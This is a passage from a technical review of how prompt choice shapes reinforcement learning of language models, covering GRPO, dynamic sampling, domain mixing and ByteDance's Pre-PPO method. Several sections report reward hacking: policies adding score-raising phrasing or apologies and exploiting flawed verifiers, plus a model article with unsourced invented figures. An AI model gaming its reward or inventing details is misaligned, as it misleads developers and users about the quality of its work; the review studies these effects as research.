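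They also kept the reinforcement learning data fixed and varied the pre-training data. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used a story setting that was rare or absent in the pre-training data. If the setting did appear there, it was only in the simplest problems. When the model had seen almost no examples of the setting in pre-training, it did not learn to reason in it. When at least 1% of the pre-training data used the setting, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems in that setting by up to 60%. The experiments used tiny models and one kind of problem, so the 1% figure may not apply to other models or problems.

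### Is selection GRPO's main advantage?

In GRPO, a group of answers that all receive the same reward has no effect, so in practice the model trains on prompts that it sometimes solves. A simpler method might do as well if it received the same prompts. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model answers each prompt many times and then learns to imitate the answers that the verifier accepted.

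The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and then, for example, count what remained. Chaudhry sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and called a problem easy if at least six were right and hard if at most one was. The easy set had 100 prompts, and the mixed set had about a third from each difficulty level. The curated set kept the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the model had solved at least once but not every time. In the table, scores after training are means of three runs, and scores for the untrained model come from a single run.

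| Training | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO, hard test problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Easy set | 65.9% | 74.3% | 40.7% |
| Mixed set | 69.6% | 78.8% | 58.0% |
| Curated set | 66.9% | 77.8% | 52.7% |

GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 points on every set, even though Chaudhry had tuned only rejection sampling. Curating the prompts didn't help rejection sampling, contrary to the prediction recorded before the experiment, so the choice of prompts does not explain GRPO's lead here. But this version of rejection sampling was weak. It sampled only once, from the untrained model, and kept every correct answer, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers it learned from in the mixed set came from the hard prompts. Three rounds with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap on the curated set.

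The curated set left out 7 prompts that the model had always solved and 20 that it had never solved, which changed GRPO's score by only one point. The reward here depended only on correctness, and the prompts that the model never solved seem to have done little harm. This makes it less likely that such prompts alone caused the losses in the small models.

With GRPO, models trained on mixed prompts scored 4.4 points higher than models trained on easy ones, but the three runs on easy prompts ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, so Chaudhry treats the difference as inconclusive. Most of the improvement over the base model was on hard test problems. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that, on problems within the range of pre-training, reinforcement learning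 improved reliability but left the set of solvable problems about the same.

### Dynamic sampling

A developer can also filter prompts during training, when their pass rates are changing. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed prompts, silent groups made up 26–29% of the total over the first 25 steps, but 61–70% by the end of training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced a procedure called dynamic sampling to deal with this:

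1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of answers to each. They used 16 answers per prompt.
2. Score the answers, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
3. Discard every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.
4. Put the remaining groups in a buffer. If it holds less than a full batch of 512 prompts, go back to step 1.
5. Calculate the advantages as in GRPO and update the model.

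Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes added one at a time to GRPO in training Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. The first four changes, which dealt with overlong answers, the limit on each update and the weighting of long answers, together raised the score to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Those eight points measure its effect in a run that already had the other four changes.

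Discarding silent groups should leave the average direction of the update roughly unchanged, since DAPO has no KL penalty and these groups therefore contribute nothing. It does increase the number of useful groups in each update. If 60% of groups are silent, plain GRPO with 512 prompts averages over about 205 useful groups. Dynamic sampling averages over 512, but the model has to answer about 1,280 prompts to produce them. This makes the update less noisy, much as a larger batch would, but takes 2.5 times as many rollouts. Yu and colleagues found that training still took no longer overall, because it needed fewer steps and most of the waiting time in each step comes from a few very long answers.

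Dynamic sampling does not always help. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The best results came from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off.

### Does filtering favor penalties over rewards?

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, proved that dynamic sampling affects right and wrong answers to the same prompt unequally. Consider a wrong answer in a group of G. Its group is silent only if the other G − 1 answers are wrong too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(G − 1). Without filtering, these wrong answers have an advantage of zero and dilute the average penalty. With filtering, they disappear, so the average penalty on the remaining wrong answers grows by the factor

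1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)).

For right answers, the same argument gives a factor of 1 / (1 − p^(G − 1)). At p = 0.1 and G = 8, the average penalty on a wrong answer grows by a factor of 1.92, while the average reward for a right answer barely changes. At G = 16, the factor for wrong answers falls to 1.26. The two factors are equal at p = 0.5, and above that the factor for right answers is larger.

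Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the model learns to avoid its mistakes instead of learning from its rare successes. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns the average per answer. Filtering doesn't change the advantages within each remaining group, which still add up to zero. The average penalty rises only because filtering removes wrong answers that had no penalty.

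Their proposed remedy doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half the answers in a group are correct. This raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Multiplying the advantage by 2.5 instead gave 36.3% and 44.5%. The extra weight on rare successes evidently helped these models, whether or not dynamic sampling had created the need for it. Doubling the advantage would also strengthen the effect of a lucky guess, such as the one in the previous section that taught a model to stop showing its reasoning.

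### Predicting pass rates before sampling

Dynamic sampling discovers that a prompt is useless only after the model has answered it many times. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, instead predict each pass rate from earlier rollouts. For every prompt they keep a count of passes, a, and a count of failures, b, both starting at 1. When the model produces k new rollouts on the prompt and s of them pass, the counts become:

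a′ = λa + (1 − λ) + s

b′ = λb + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

The estimated pass rate is a′ / (a′ + b′). The number λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of old results because the model has changed since they were collected. Suppose λ = 0.5 and two of the first eight rollouts pass. The counts become 3 and 7, for an estimate of 0.30. If six of the next eight pass, the counts become 8 and 6, and the estimate rises to 0.57. Weighting all the rollouts equally would have given 0.50.

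To choose a batch, the method draws a random value for each candidate prompt from a distribution based on that prompt's counts, then takes the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. The values vary most for prompts with few rollouts, so the method occasionally selects some of these. The model writes answers only to the prompts in the batch.

Qu and colleagues compared this with random selection and dynamic sampling on two models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

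| Model | Selection | Average score | Rollouts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Random | 48.6% | 737,000 |
| | Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 |
| | Prediction | 51.8% | 737,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | Random | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| | Dynamic sampling | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
| | Prediction | 62.2% | 287,000 |

Prediction nearly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of the rollouts. Its lead over random selection may be larger than usual, because performance collapsed during training with random selection on these problems. But prediction also beat random selection on Countdown, even under PPO with one rollout per prompt, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 69.1%. PPO has no groups that could lose their training signal when all their rewards are equal, so prompts of medium difficulty must also help in some other way. One likely reason is that their rewards vary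 most.

### Keeping hard prompts in the run

A rule that favors pass rates near 0.5 puts little weight on hard prompts, even ones the model could learn to solve. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that many groups of rollouts provide no training signal only because the groups are too small. On one collection of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26.5% with a single attempt but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. They therefore give hard prompts more rollouts instead of discarding them.

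Xiong and colleagues replace the average pass rate in the training objective with the average of its logarithm. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. In one version of their method, each prompt gets rollouts in proportion to 1/√p, where p is its estimated pass rate, so a prompt at 0.04 gets four times as many as one at 0.64. Another version keeps sampling answers to a prompt until it has enough correct ones. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total number of rollouts.

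Another option is to save the hard prompts for later. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, did this with a 72-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs in real software and writes tests for them. They began reinforcement learning with 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 steps, they added 500 problems that the current model had failed in all 16 attempts. Such problems can still be solvable, since a model with a pass rate of 5% fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. As training raises the pass rate, more of these problems produce both successes and failures.

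Kimi-Dev fixed 60.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. That score is weak evidence about the schedule, because the model had also trained on about 150 billion tokens of additional data, mostly about software, and it wrote 40 candidate fixes and 40 candidate tests for each bug to choose the final answer. With one fix and one test, it scored 48.0%. Yang and colleagues also found that the verifier occasionally rewarded tests that did not properly reproduce the reported bug. Adding harder tasks over time can affect how often a model exploits such flaws in a verifier, as a later section on the order of coding tasks describes.

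## Mixing mathematics, code, puzzles and chat

The effect of a prompt's subject on what a model learns is hard to isolate, because the subject usually determines whether a verifier or a reward model scores the answers. If a model trained on mathematics differs from one trained on chat, either the prompts or the reward could be the cause. Even answers to exam questions are often hard for a program to check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data, and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions, had a single numerical answer that simple rules could verify.

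### Separating the prompts from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, keeping the other settings almost identical. The prompts came from three pools: competition problems from MATH, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and chat prompts such as a request for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model without access to reference answers.

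Each cell in the grid below gives the score after training with the verifier, then the score after training with the reward model. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often another model rates the trained model's answers above those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
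| Mathematics | 79.8 / 78.8 | 82.9 / 81.1 | 29.9 / 34.3 | 64.2 / 65.8 |
| Web questions | 77.6 / 78.6 | 84.2 / 78.0 | 35.1 / 47.8 | 65.9 / 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | – / 78.6 | – / 81.1 | – / 54.0 | – / 76.6 |
| Chat | – / 79.2 | – / 82.3 | – / 61.2 | – / 79.4 |
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |

For mathematics and code, neither choice made much difference. Training on the chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on competition problems with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on the competition problems gave a slightly higher score on the much harder AIME (14.3% against 11.7%). It also raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of the runs with a different random seed, most scores moved by up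 to two points, so the runs' MATH-500 scores are too close to rank reliably.

Performance on open-ended requests depended on the combination of prompts and reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that answers to a competition problem differ mainly in the result, which leaves less for a reward model to improve. With the reward model fixed, the score rose as the prompts became more open-ended, from 34.3 for mathematics to 61.2 for chat. Using more verifiable prompts did not produce similar scores, as General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3.

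The ranking held with a second judge, and a similar pattern appeared with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but length doesn't explain its lead. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and on Arena-Hard the model still led the mathematics-trained one 77.0 to 62.8 after scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

Training the base model on mathematics with a verifier raised its Arena-Hard score by 38 points, compared with 53 for chat with a reward model, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model is too strong for this model. Some of the gain from mathematics probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, 25.6% of the model's Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit, and after mathematics training only 3.2% did. The conclusion holds up better for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow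 instructions. Training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to about 23, while chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

### How much of the gain is format

The larger base model's scores cast doubt on whether the code gains reflect better programming. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, far below the smaller model's 58.5%, and then between 85% and 90% after each of four different runs. It probably lost points at first for the form of its answers, since it is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming than a smaller model of the same family. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, its score rose from 9.8% to 43.1% when Yin and colleagues repaired line breaks and tabs that it had written as literal codes. Training on any subject could remove such mistakes.

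On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all answers to about 20%, while format errors were rare even before training. But the reasoning errors included degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, so cleaner writing may account for part of the fall. The Llama model gained much less, whichever prompts it was trained on. Its MATH-500 score went from 43.6% to between 42.6% and 47.8%, and its HumanEval score changed by less than two points. The finding that training on chat prompts improves mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics prompts may therefore hold mainly for base models, which have a lot to gain from learning to answer properly.

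The effect of adding more chat prompts is also uncertain, because longer training may explain most of the improvement. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts, the AlpacaEval score reached 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2. But Yin and colleagues fixed the number of passes through each set, so the three runs lasted 15, 30 and 60 steps. After 40 steps, the model with 5,000 prompts scored 45.1, no better than the model with 3,000 prompts after 30.

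### Using both rewards

A developer who wants a model to be good at both mathematics and chat can mix the prompts and choose how to score each half. When Yin and colleagues scored the mathematics half with a verifier and the chat half with the reward model, the trained model scored 81.0% on MATH-500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval. With the reward model on both halves, the scores were 78.6% and 54.0. The gain in mathematics is unreliable, because a second run with the reward model alone scored 80.6%. The loss on AlpacaEval is much larger than the difference between the two runs that used only the reward model. That loss may depend on how the two rewards were scaled. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's, and a different divisor would have changed how strongly the chat prompts affected the update.

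They also applied the rewards one after the other, which doubled the training. Mathematics with a verifier followed by chat gave the best MATH-500 score, 83.2%, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2. Web questions in the second stage lowered it only to 60.4. (Some developers start with code and mathematics for another reason, to limit reward hacking, which the next section covers.)

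### Mathematics, code and puzzles

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared three subjects in which a program can check the answers. They ran GRPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested each trained model on all three subjects.

Training on puzzles often improved mathematics scores. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out from characters' statements which of them are lying, raised MATH-500 scores from 56.4% to 68.4% for the base model and from 69.0% to 73.2% for the instruction-tuned one. But after training on a set of logic puzzles with a fixed layout, the instruction-tuned model's score on the number game Countdown fell from 24.4% to 2.5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to that layout. Training on mathematics raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 22.4% but lowered its average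 code score from 67.5% to 64.2%.

Training on code had opposite effects on the two models. The instruction-tuned model improved on MATH-500, to 72.0%, and on knights-and-knaves puzzles, from 10.1% to 17.6%. The base model got worse on both, falling to 50.8% on MATH-500 and from 17.9% to 13.9% on the puzzles. Li and colleagues read the base model's answers and found that code training had made their format inconsistent on other tasks, so the scoring program often could not extract a result. Code training may therefore have restricted how the base model wrote its answers more than how it reasoned.

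Several of the other losses look like format problems too. Training the base model on mathematics and puzzles together cut its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 25.0%, while its MBPP score stayed at 64.8%. A real loss of programming ability should have lowered both. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts included none.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the template, the fixed text around each question. The instruction-tuned model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template used in training and 1.8% with another. The same puzzle training seemed to lower the base model's MBPP score from 64.8% to 51.8%, but the trained model scored 64.4% with the other template.

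Mixing all three subjects gave the highest average over the seven tests, 56.6%, compared with 50.9% for the best pair, puzzles and code. But the model averaged 49.7% on puzzles, down from 62.0% when it trained on puzzles alone.

### Training together or merging experts

A developer can train a separate expert on each subject and combine the experts afterwards, instead of mixing subjects in one run. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches on five subjects: mathematics, code, science, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. The researchers first gave Qwen3-4B-Base supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples. They then ran GRPO either for 1,000 steps on all five subjects together or for 400 steps on each one separately. They tried combining the experts by merging their weights in several ways, and also by distillation, in which a new model writes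 answers and learns to match the word probabilities of the expert in each subject.

Joint training, distillation and the best direct merge scored nearly the same, averaging 61.2%, 61.6% and 61.0% over nine tests. Joint training needed 58.3% of the computing time of the separate runs plus distillation, and about 64% of that of the separate runs alone, which are enough for a direct merge. When the researchers cut the five separate runs to 200 steps each, to match the 1,000 steps of joint training, the merged model averaged only 57.0%. This comparison somewhat favored joint training, since the five short runs would have used about a fifth less computing time than joint training if their computing time was proportional to their number of steps.

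Training on all the subjects together caused little interference between them. The jointly trained model scored 81.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics expert. Only about a quarter of its prompts were mathematics, fewer than the expert had, so the other subjects must have helped. On one of the coding tests, it scored 63.2%, compared with 65.0% for the code expert. The models also differed on individual problems in ways the averages don't show. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the jointly trained model did better than the mathematics expert on 12 and worse on 9. Its pass rate was 55% on a problem where the expert's was 5%, and 58% on another where the expert's was 81%.

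Performance on agent tasks benefited least from training on other subjects. Training on any one of the other four left the score on a tool-use test at 49% to 51%, about where it started. Training on agent tasks alone raised it to 59.1%. Joint training raised it to 60.7%, so the other subjects may help once the prompt set includes some tool use.

Interference between subjects is easier to see when one of them disappears from the prompts. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model first on code, then on mathematics, question answering and creative writing. Its mathematics score was 66.5% after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.7% after the question answering and creative writing stages. A short final round of mathematics training brought it back to 66.0%. Training on all four subjects together gave 64.8%. These are single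 runs, but the drop of about nine points is large compared with the other differences.

The drop also tests the earlier account of interference, in which the effect of one prompt on another depends on the inner product of their gradients. Ding and colleagues measured the gradients for mathematics and question answering during joint training and found them almost at right angles, so by that account training on one should barely affect the other. But this prediction applies only to small steps. Over hundreds of steps, the weights can move far enough for the curvature of the objective to matter, and Ding and colleagues argue that this is how question answering damaged mathematics.

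Reports on larger models are mixed. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on one subject after another. The first stage, which used a reward model, also improved reasoning, and later stages rarely undid earlier gains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a wider range of tasks and saw some scores fall. They recovered them by distilling from the best earlier version of the model in each subject. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes mixing the reasoning subjects in one run but training agent tasks separately, because the two kinds of task can conflict. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), developers of frontier models often train separate experts and then combine them.

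### Why the results disagree

Chat prompts greatly improved mathematics and code for Yin and colleagues, but when Ding and colleagues trained on creative writing alone, mathematics fell from 43.2% to 39.8% and code from 29.6% to 28.2%. Yin and colleagues started from a base model. Ding and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from learning to finish an answer. About a quarter of the chat prompts also concerned technology and computing, whereas creative writing is a single kind of task. No experiment here varied either the starting model or the type of prompt while holding the other fixed.

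What the base model learned in pre-training may also affect which subjects improve when it is trained on others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 prompts from each of six subjects. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects. Logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved mainly after training on their own prompts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those abilities. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped most on the easier tests, which is consistent with the small lead that mathematics prompts kept on the AIME, a harder test.

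Cheng and colleagues also found that the difficulty of mathematics problems affects transfer to other subjects. Keeping mainly the harder problems raised the score on MATH-500 from 75.8% to 78.6% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Prompts chosen to suit one subject, like the hard subsets in the previous section, can therefore be worse for another.

Differences in evaluation explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the study by Li and colleagues, the base model solved 0.3% of a set of zebra puzzles, which involve matching people to their attributes from a list of clues. After training on mathematics, code or other puzzles, it solved between 18% and 35%. The similar jump across all three kinds of training suggests that the base model was failing because of formatting. On Cheng and colleagues' own set of zebra puzzles, two models of the same size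 that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored about 1%.

### Habits other than task skill

None of these experiments measured refusal, abstention or reward hacking. A prompt set can teach a habit such as refusal only if the reward favors it. A verifier that checks only the final number gives a polite answer and a rude one the same reward, but a reward model that scores chat responses can reward more kinds of behavior. About 4% of the chat pool came from FalseQA, a collection of questions built on false premises, so the reward model could give higher scores to answers that pointed out the mistake. Yin and colleagues did not test whether the model learned to do so, and a high AlpacaEval score doesn't show that it did. The score also doesn't show how many harmful requests a mixture needs to teach refusal, which a later section covers.

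Models with the same task skill can also score differently when judging their own work. In *To Mix or To Merge*, each model judged whether its own written reasoning supported a correct answer. The supervised fine-tuned model scored 83.3, the directly merged model 82.3, and the jointly trained model only 58.1. On instruction-following tasks, the jointly trained model scored 27.5, although it had completed about 93% of those tasks correctly. It probably either rejected correct work or failed to give a readable verdict, which the researchers counted as a rejection. The low score may therefore reflect a problem with the format of its verdicts rather than a loss of judgment.

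A habit may also fail to carry over to a new setting. The instruction-tuned model in the study by Li and colleagues lost nearly all its measured mathematical ability when the template changed, and a habit of refusing or admitting uncertainty could depend on the template in the same way. Moving to agent tasks is a larger change, because the model also acts through tools. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on text alone left tool use almost unchanged, so a developer who has tested a habit only in chat would have to test it again in agent tasks.

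## Five million extra prompts and an imperfect reward model

Reward models make mistakes, and extra prompts give the policy more opportunities to exploit them.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter chat model with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts in chat, mathematics and code. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model that learned from human preferences.) One reward model scored all the answers, even in mathematics. The reward rose steadily, but scores on MATH and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

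Hou and colleagues suspected errors in the reward model. Replacing it with a larger one slightly raised the average score on five tests, from 52.3% to 53.5% with four rollouts per prompt. They advised developers to collect as many varied prompts as possible for training the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones for training the policy. However, they tracked scores during training and didn't compare prompt sets of different sizes, so they can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of more training steps.

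### A larger prompt set with the same score

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, compared two prompt sets directly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators. They added five million more, mostly open-source prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. (A figure caption gives six million new prompts, but the main text gives five million twice and an appendix puts the training set at about six million, so the caption probably counts both.)

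They trained with PPO and used three kinds of reward:

- For code, verifiers ran the program against tests.
- For mathematics and other reasoning prompts, a generative reward model, which is a language model that compares two answers, compared the policy's answer with a known solution.
- For everything else, the same model compared the policy's answer with a reference. To make the reference, the supervised fine-tuned model wrote several answers and a second reward model picked the best.

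The generative reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the answer is as good as the reference. Other developers use similar rewards, such as the one described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which also compares each answer with a fixed reference and penalizes length.

The smaller of ByteDance's two models, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 overall on an internal test set after training on either the original million prompts or the expanded set. With the expanded set, its coding score was 0.7 points higher and its knowledge score 0.9 higher, but its score on tasks unlike the training data was 1.5 lower. The overall score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

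In a run of fixed length, adding prompts also means using the old ones less. If every prompt was equally likely to be drawn, five in six rollouts came from the new prompts, so the experiment mostly replaced the original training data.

### Scores that were too good

The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which means they appeared to beat the reference answers. That was implausible, because a single answer should rarely beat the best of several from the same model. Shen and colleagues estimate that even after reinforcement learning, their models did only about as well as the best of five answers from the supervised fine-tuned model, so they should beat a best-of-five reference about half the time.

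When they read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained phrasing patterns that raised the score without improving the content. This reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. They give no counts, so the strength of this relationship is unknown.

There is a statistical reason to expect it. Write the score of an answer as

s = q + e

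where q is the score the answer deserves and e is the reward model's error. Prompts with a high s tend to have both a high q and a high e. If q and e vary independently and with the same distribution around their averages, then on average half of any excess in s is error. Choosing the prompts with the highest scores therefore also selects those on which the reward model is most generous.

Training makes this worse, because the policy moves toward whatever raises s, and raising e is often easier than raising q. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept adding apologies until training collapsed. Such a habit can also spread to other prompts, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them.

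### Pre-PPO

Shen and colleagues responded by selecting prompts that were harder to exploit. Their method, which they call Pre-PPO, has four steps:

1. Score the small model's answers to the new prompts with the generative reward model.
2. Normalize the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest normalized scores, which is about 500,000.
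4. Add these to the original million and train again.

The second step matters because typical scores differ between domains. If stories averaged 0.9 and mathematics 0.6, a single cutoff would keep mostly mathematics prompts. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) reports that a single cutoff shifted the mix of prompt topics in this way.

Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But the larger selections also raised the new prompts' share of the full set, from a third with the 10% selection to half with 20% and 71% with 50%. Shen and colleagues report no run with a random tenth of the new prompts, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding fewer prompts.

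To see which prompts Pre-PPO removed, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. In creative writing and role-play, prompts whose answers differed widely had the high scores, so Pre-PPO removed them. In mathematics and logic, it removed prompts whose answers were nearly alike.

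A high score therefore probably means different things in the two groups. A mathematics prompt with high scores and similar answers is likely one the model can already solve, so it has little value because its pass rate is high. A creative prompt with high scores is more likely to be one that the reward model scores incorrectly. Putting the removed mathematics and logic prompts back slightly improved the overall result, which supports this explanation, and the harm came mainly from the high-scoring creative prompts.

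### Code first, then mathematics, then everything

The second change was to the order of the prompts. Shen and colleagues began with coding prompts alone, gradually added mathematics, and finally used the full mixture. They chose code first because they considered unit tests the hardest reward to exploit. (Models can hack unit tests too, as the next section describes.)

They based this order on how long each reward remained useful. On tasks scored by verifiers, test scores improved for the whole run. With the generative reward model and a known solution, they improved until about step 2,800. With a reference picked from the model's own answers, they improved only until about step 2,100 and then fell. (On mathematics the paper is inconsistent, since one passage describes steady improvement in the first run and another a rise followed by a decline.)

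Starting with code leaves the policy fewer steps to exploit the weakest reward. If that reward always stayed useful for 2,100 steps, a 4,000-step run could introduce the general prompts at about step 1,900 and finish near peak performance on them. But the limit may not be fixed, because a model already trained on code might take more or fewer steps to start exploiting the reward model's flaws.

Shen and colleagues suggest a second benefit, that code teaches the model to attend to small differences, because two programs can differ by one character and only one of them may work. Their generative reward model gave clearly different scores to similar answers when it had a known solution, but not when it had only a picked reference answer. They hypothesize that a model trained early on creative prompts learns to rely on obvious differences and then struggles to learn finer ones. They did not test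 this separately from the effect of reward hacking.

### What the two changes achieved

They applied both changes to the 25-billion-parameter model and to one with about 150 billion parameters. The second test set was harder than the first and shared some prompts with it. The last two columns show gains over training on the original million prompts.

| Model and test set | Original prompts | Both changes | Coding gain | Science and mathematics gain |
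|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion, first set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| 25 billion, harder set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| 150 billion, first set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| 150 billion, harder set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +2.1 | +3.9 |

The overall gains are small. Shen and colleagues interpret the slightly larger gains on the harder set as evidence of strong generalization, but the gains on the two sets differ by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

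Most of the improvement in the large model came from Pre-PPO. On the harder set, Pre-PPO alone raised the score from 34.0 to 35.1, and adding the code-first schedule raised it to 35.4. The schedule added 1.1 points in science and mathematics and 1.2 in coding, but lowered the score by 0.8 on tasks unlike the training data.

In the small model, each change helped on its own. With the schedule, coding passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps, which is unsurprising because the run began with only code. Pre-PPO made no visible difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the baseline leveled off while the Pre-PPO model kept improving until about step 4,000. This timing fits the idea that the selected prompts are harder to exploit, since reward hacking takes time to develop. The evidence is indirect, because Shen and colleagues do not report how many answers exploited the reward model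 before and after the change.

Human graders also preferred the new version of the large model, giving it 67.6 overall compared with 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01). Only one of the five categories, science and mathematics, showed a significant gain on its own. In one genetics problem about fruit flies, the baseline included short-winged flies among the parents of the next generation. The new model left them out, as the problem required, and gave the right ratio.

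Another example shows that human preference also has weaknesses. The prompt asked for a news-style article on waste sorting, with any sums of money in the title. Neither model did this. Shen and colleagues present the new model's article as the better one, but it said that Shanghai had spent about 20 billion yuan and Beijing about 15 billion, and gave no source for either figure. Graders who reward rich content might also reward invented details.

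The gains also need to be compared with the variation between training runs. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a later ByteDance reasoning model, reports that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points. That figure comes from a different kind of training, and chance is a less likely explanation here because the results agree across the two model sizes. Still, confirming a gain of about one point would require repeated runs.

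Outside researchers can't easily repeat the work, because the models, the assembled prompt set, the tests and the reward system are ByteDance's own. All the results come from that one reward system. A different reward model would have different flaws, so it might give high scores to different prompts. Shen and colleagues selected the prompts only once, with the small model, to save computing time. The selection also helped the large model, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the prompts and the reward model, not just what the small model found hard. It is unknown whether selecting prompts with the large model would have worked better.

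### When a low score marks a bad prompt

Other developers discard prompts that score low. *CoT-Self-Instruct* describes sampling several answers to each machine-written prompt, rating them with a reward model, and dropping prompts whose lowest rating is poor, on the assumption that an unclear request produces at least one poor answer. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) describes rewriting low-scoring prompts instead. One of its examples asked for the length of a needle inside a monkey's ear with no context, so the answers were arbitrary. The rewritten version described a realistic veterinary situation, and the answers became consistent.

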